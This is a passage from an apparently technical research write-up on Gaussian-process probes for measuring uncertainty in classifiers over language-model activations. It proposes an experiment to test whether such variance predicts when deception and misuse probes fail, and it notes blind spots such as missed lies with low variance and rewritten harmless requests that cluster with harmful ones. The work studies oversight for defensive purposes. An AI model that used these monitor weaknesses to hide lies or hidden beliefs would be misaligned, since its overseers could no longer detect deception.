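- **Alea** is the uncertainty that would remain about the label if g(a) were known, averaged over the possible values of g(a). It can't exceed 0.69, the value for a label that is equally likely to be positive or negative.

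With no examples, the probability in the setup above is 50%, the variance of f₁ − f₂ is 4.80 and alea is 0.44. With one positive and one negative example at the same point, the probability there is also 50%, but the variance is 0.31 and alea is 0.66. The probability alone therefore doesn't distinguish a lack of examples from an apparently ambiguous label.

Wang, Ku and colleagues illustrate this difference with olives. In a 1978 study, only about 60% of people said that an olive is a fruit, although they knew perfectly well what both words mean. "Blicket" is an invented word. Someone who has seen one olive in a martini glass and heard it called a blicket can't tell whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket. The GP probe gave these results:

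| Question | Probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an olive a fruit? | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Is an olive on a tree a blicket? | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The low episteme correctly indicates that the probe has little evidence about blickets. But 91% is surprisingly high, because Wang, Ku and colleagues argue that a probability near 0 or 1 is irrational without much evidence. A user who looked only at the probabilities would trust the wrong answer more.

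As in SNGP, the variance depends on the training labels. The variance at a point is 0.89 with two positive training examples there, but 0.31 with one positive and one negative. An alarm triggered by high variance could therefore go off more easily where the training labels agree.

Wang, Ku and colleagues used the variance of f₁ − f₂ to detect unfamiliar inputs. They fitted probes to image networks for tasks such as telling dogs from cats, then mixed new images of the same kinds with images of random noise. The GP probe detected the noise about as well as the best of the other methods, which included Mahalanobis distance and distance to the nearest neighbors. Random noise is easy to detect, so a method that detects it may still miss a new kind of lie.

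### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested whether a GP's variance, or any similar measure of ignorance, predicts when a deception or misuse probe will be wrong. The closest studies address related problems. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests several kinds of probes that predict whether answers are correct, under increasingly strong shifts. Some of these probes are based on the density of the training data. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) also predicts correctness, using Bayesian linear regression on activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses Mahalanobis distance from trusted activations to detect anomalies directly, rather than to check another probe.

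*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) comes closer to a probe that warns its user. Its probe predicts when a robot will fail, and its calibration method abstains if the data can't support the error rates the user requires. On unfamiliar tasks those error rates are no longer theoretically guaranteed, but the method met them in far more runs than two other methods did.

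The existing evidence on misuse probes is mixed. When Wang, Wei and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions, requests from unfamiliar collections formed separate clusters, so a GP's variance might well rise there. But the harmless requests that GPT-4o had rewritten lay among the harmful ones, so a GP would probably flag them as harmful with low variance. Feature collapse could likewise keep variance low on other errors.

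An experiment to settle the question could go as follows:

1. Train a linear probe and a GP on the same activations and labels. Try a Matérn kernel as well as the cosine kernel.
2. Choose the layer, the kernel and its parameters on some held-out datasets, and reserve others for the final test. The reserved datasets should include several kinds of lies, models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and harmless text that is merely unusual.
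3. Scale the activations with the training data's means and standard deviations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compares this with refitting the scale on each new dataset, in tests of deception probes on three unfamiliar kinds of lies. Refitting would remove part of the shift that the variance should detect.
4. Set the linear probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of familiar honest answers, and record its errors on the reserved datasets.
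5. Within each reserved dataset, measure how well the GP's variance ranks wrong predictions above correct ones. Compare it with the linear probe's own confidence and with the distance to the nearest training example.

Measuring AUROC within each dataset prevents the variance from scoring well just because it differs between datasets. An assessor can get a good score in a similar way, by identifying which benchmark a question comes from. With 100 wrong and 300 correct predictions, the AUROC of an uninformative warning has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a score of 0.60 would be clear evidence of a useful signal.

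The GP would be worth adding if it beat the simpler warnings on most of the reserved datasets. If its variance rose on new datasets but didn't rank the errors within them, the user could still use it to decide when to label a sample. The experiment should also count missed lies separately from false alarms. Low variance on missed lies would be the most dangerous result, because the user would have no reason to check them.
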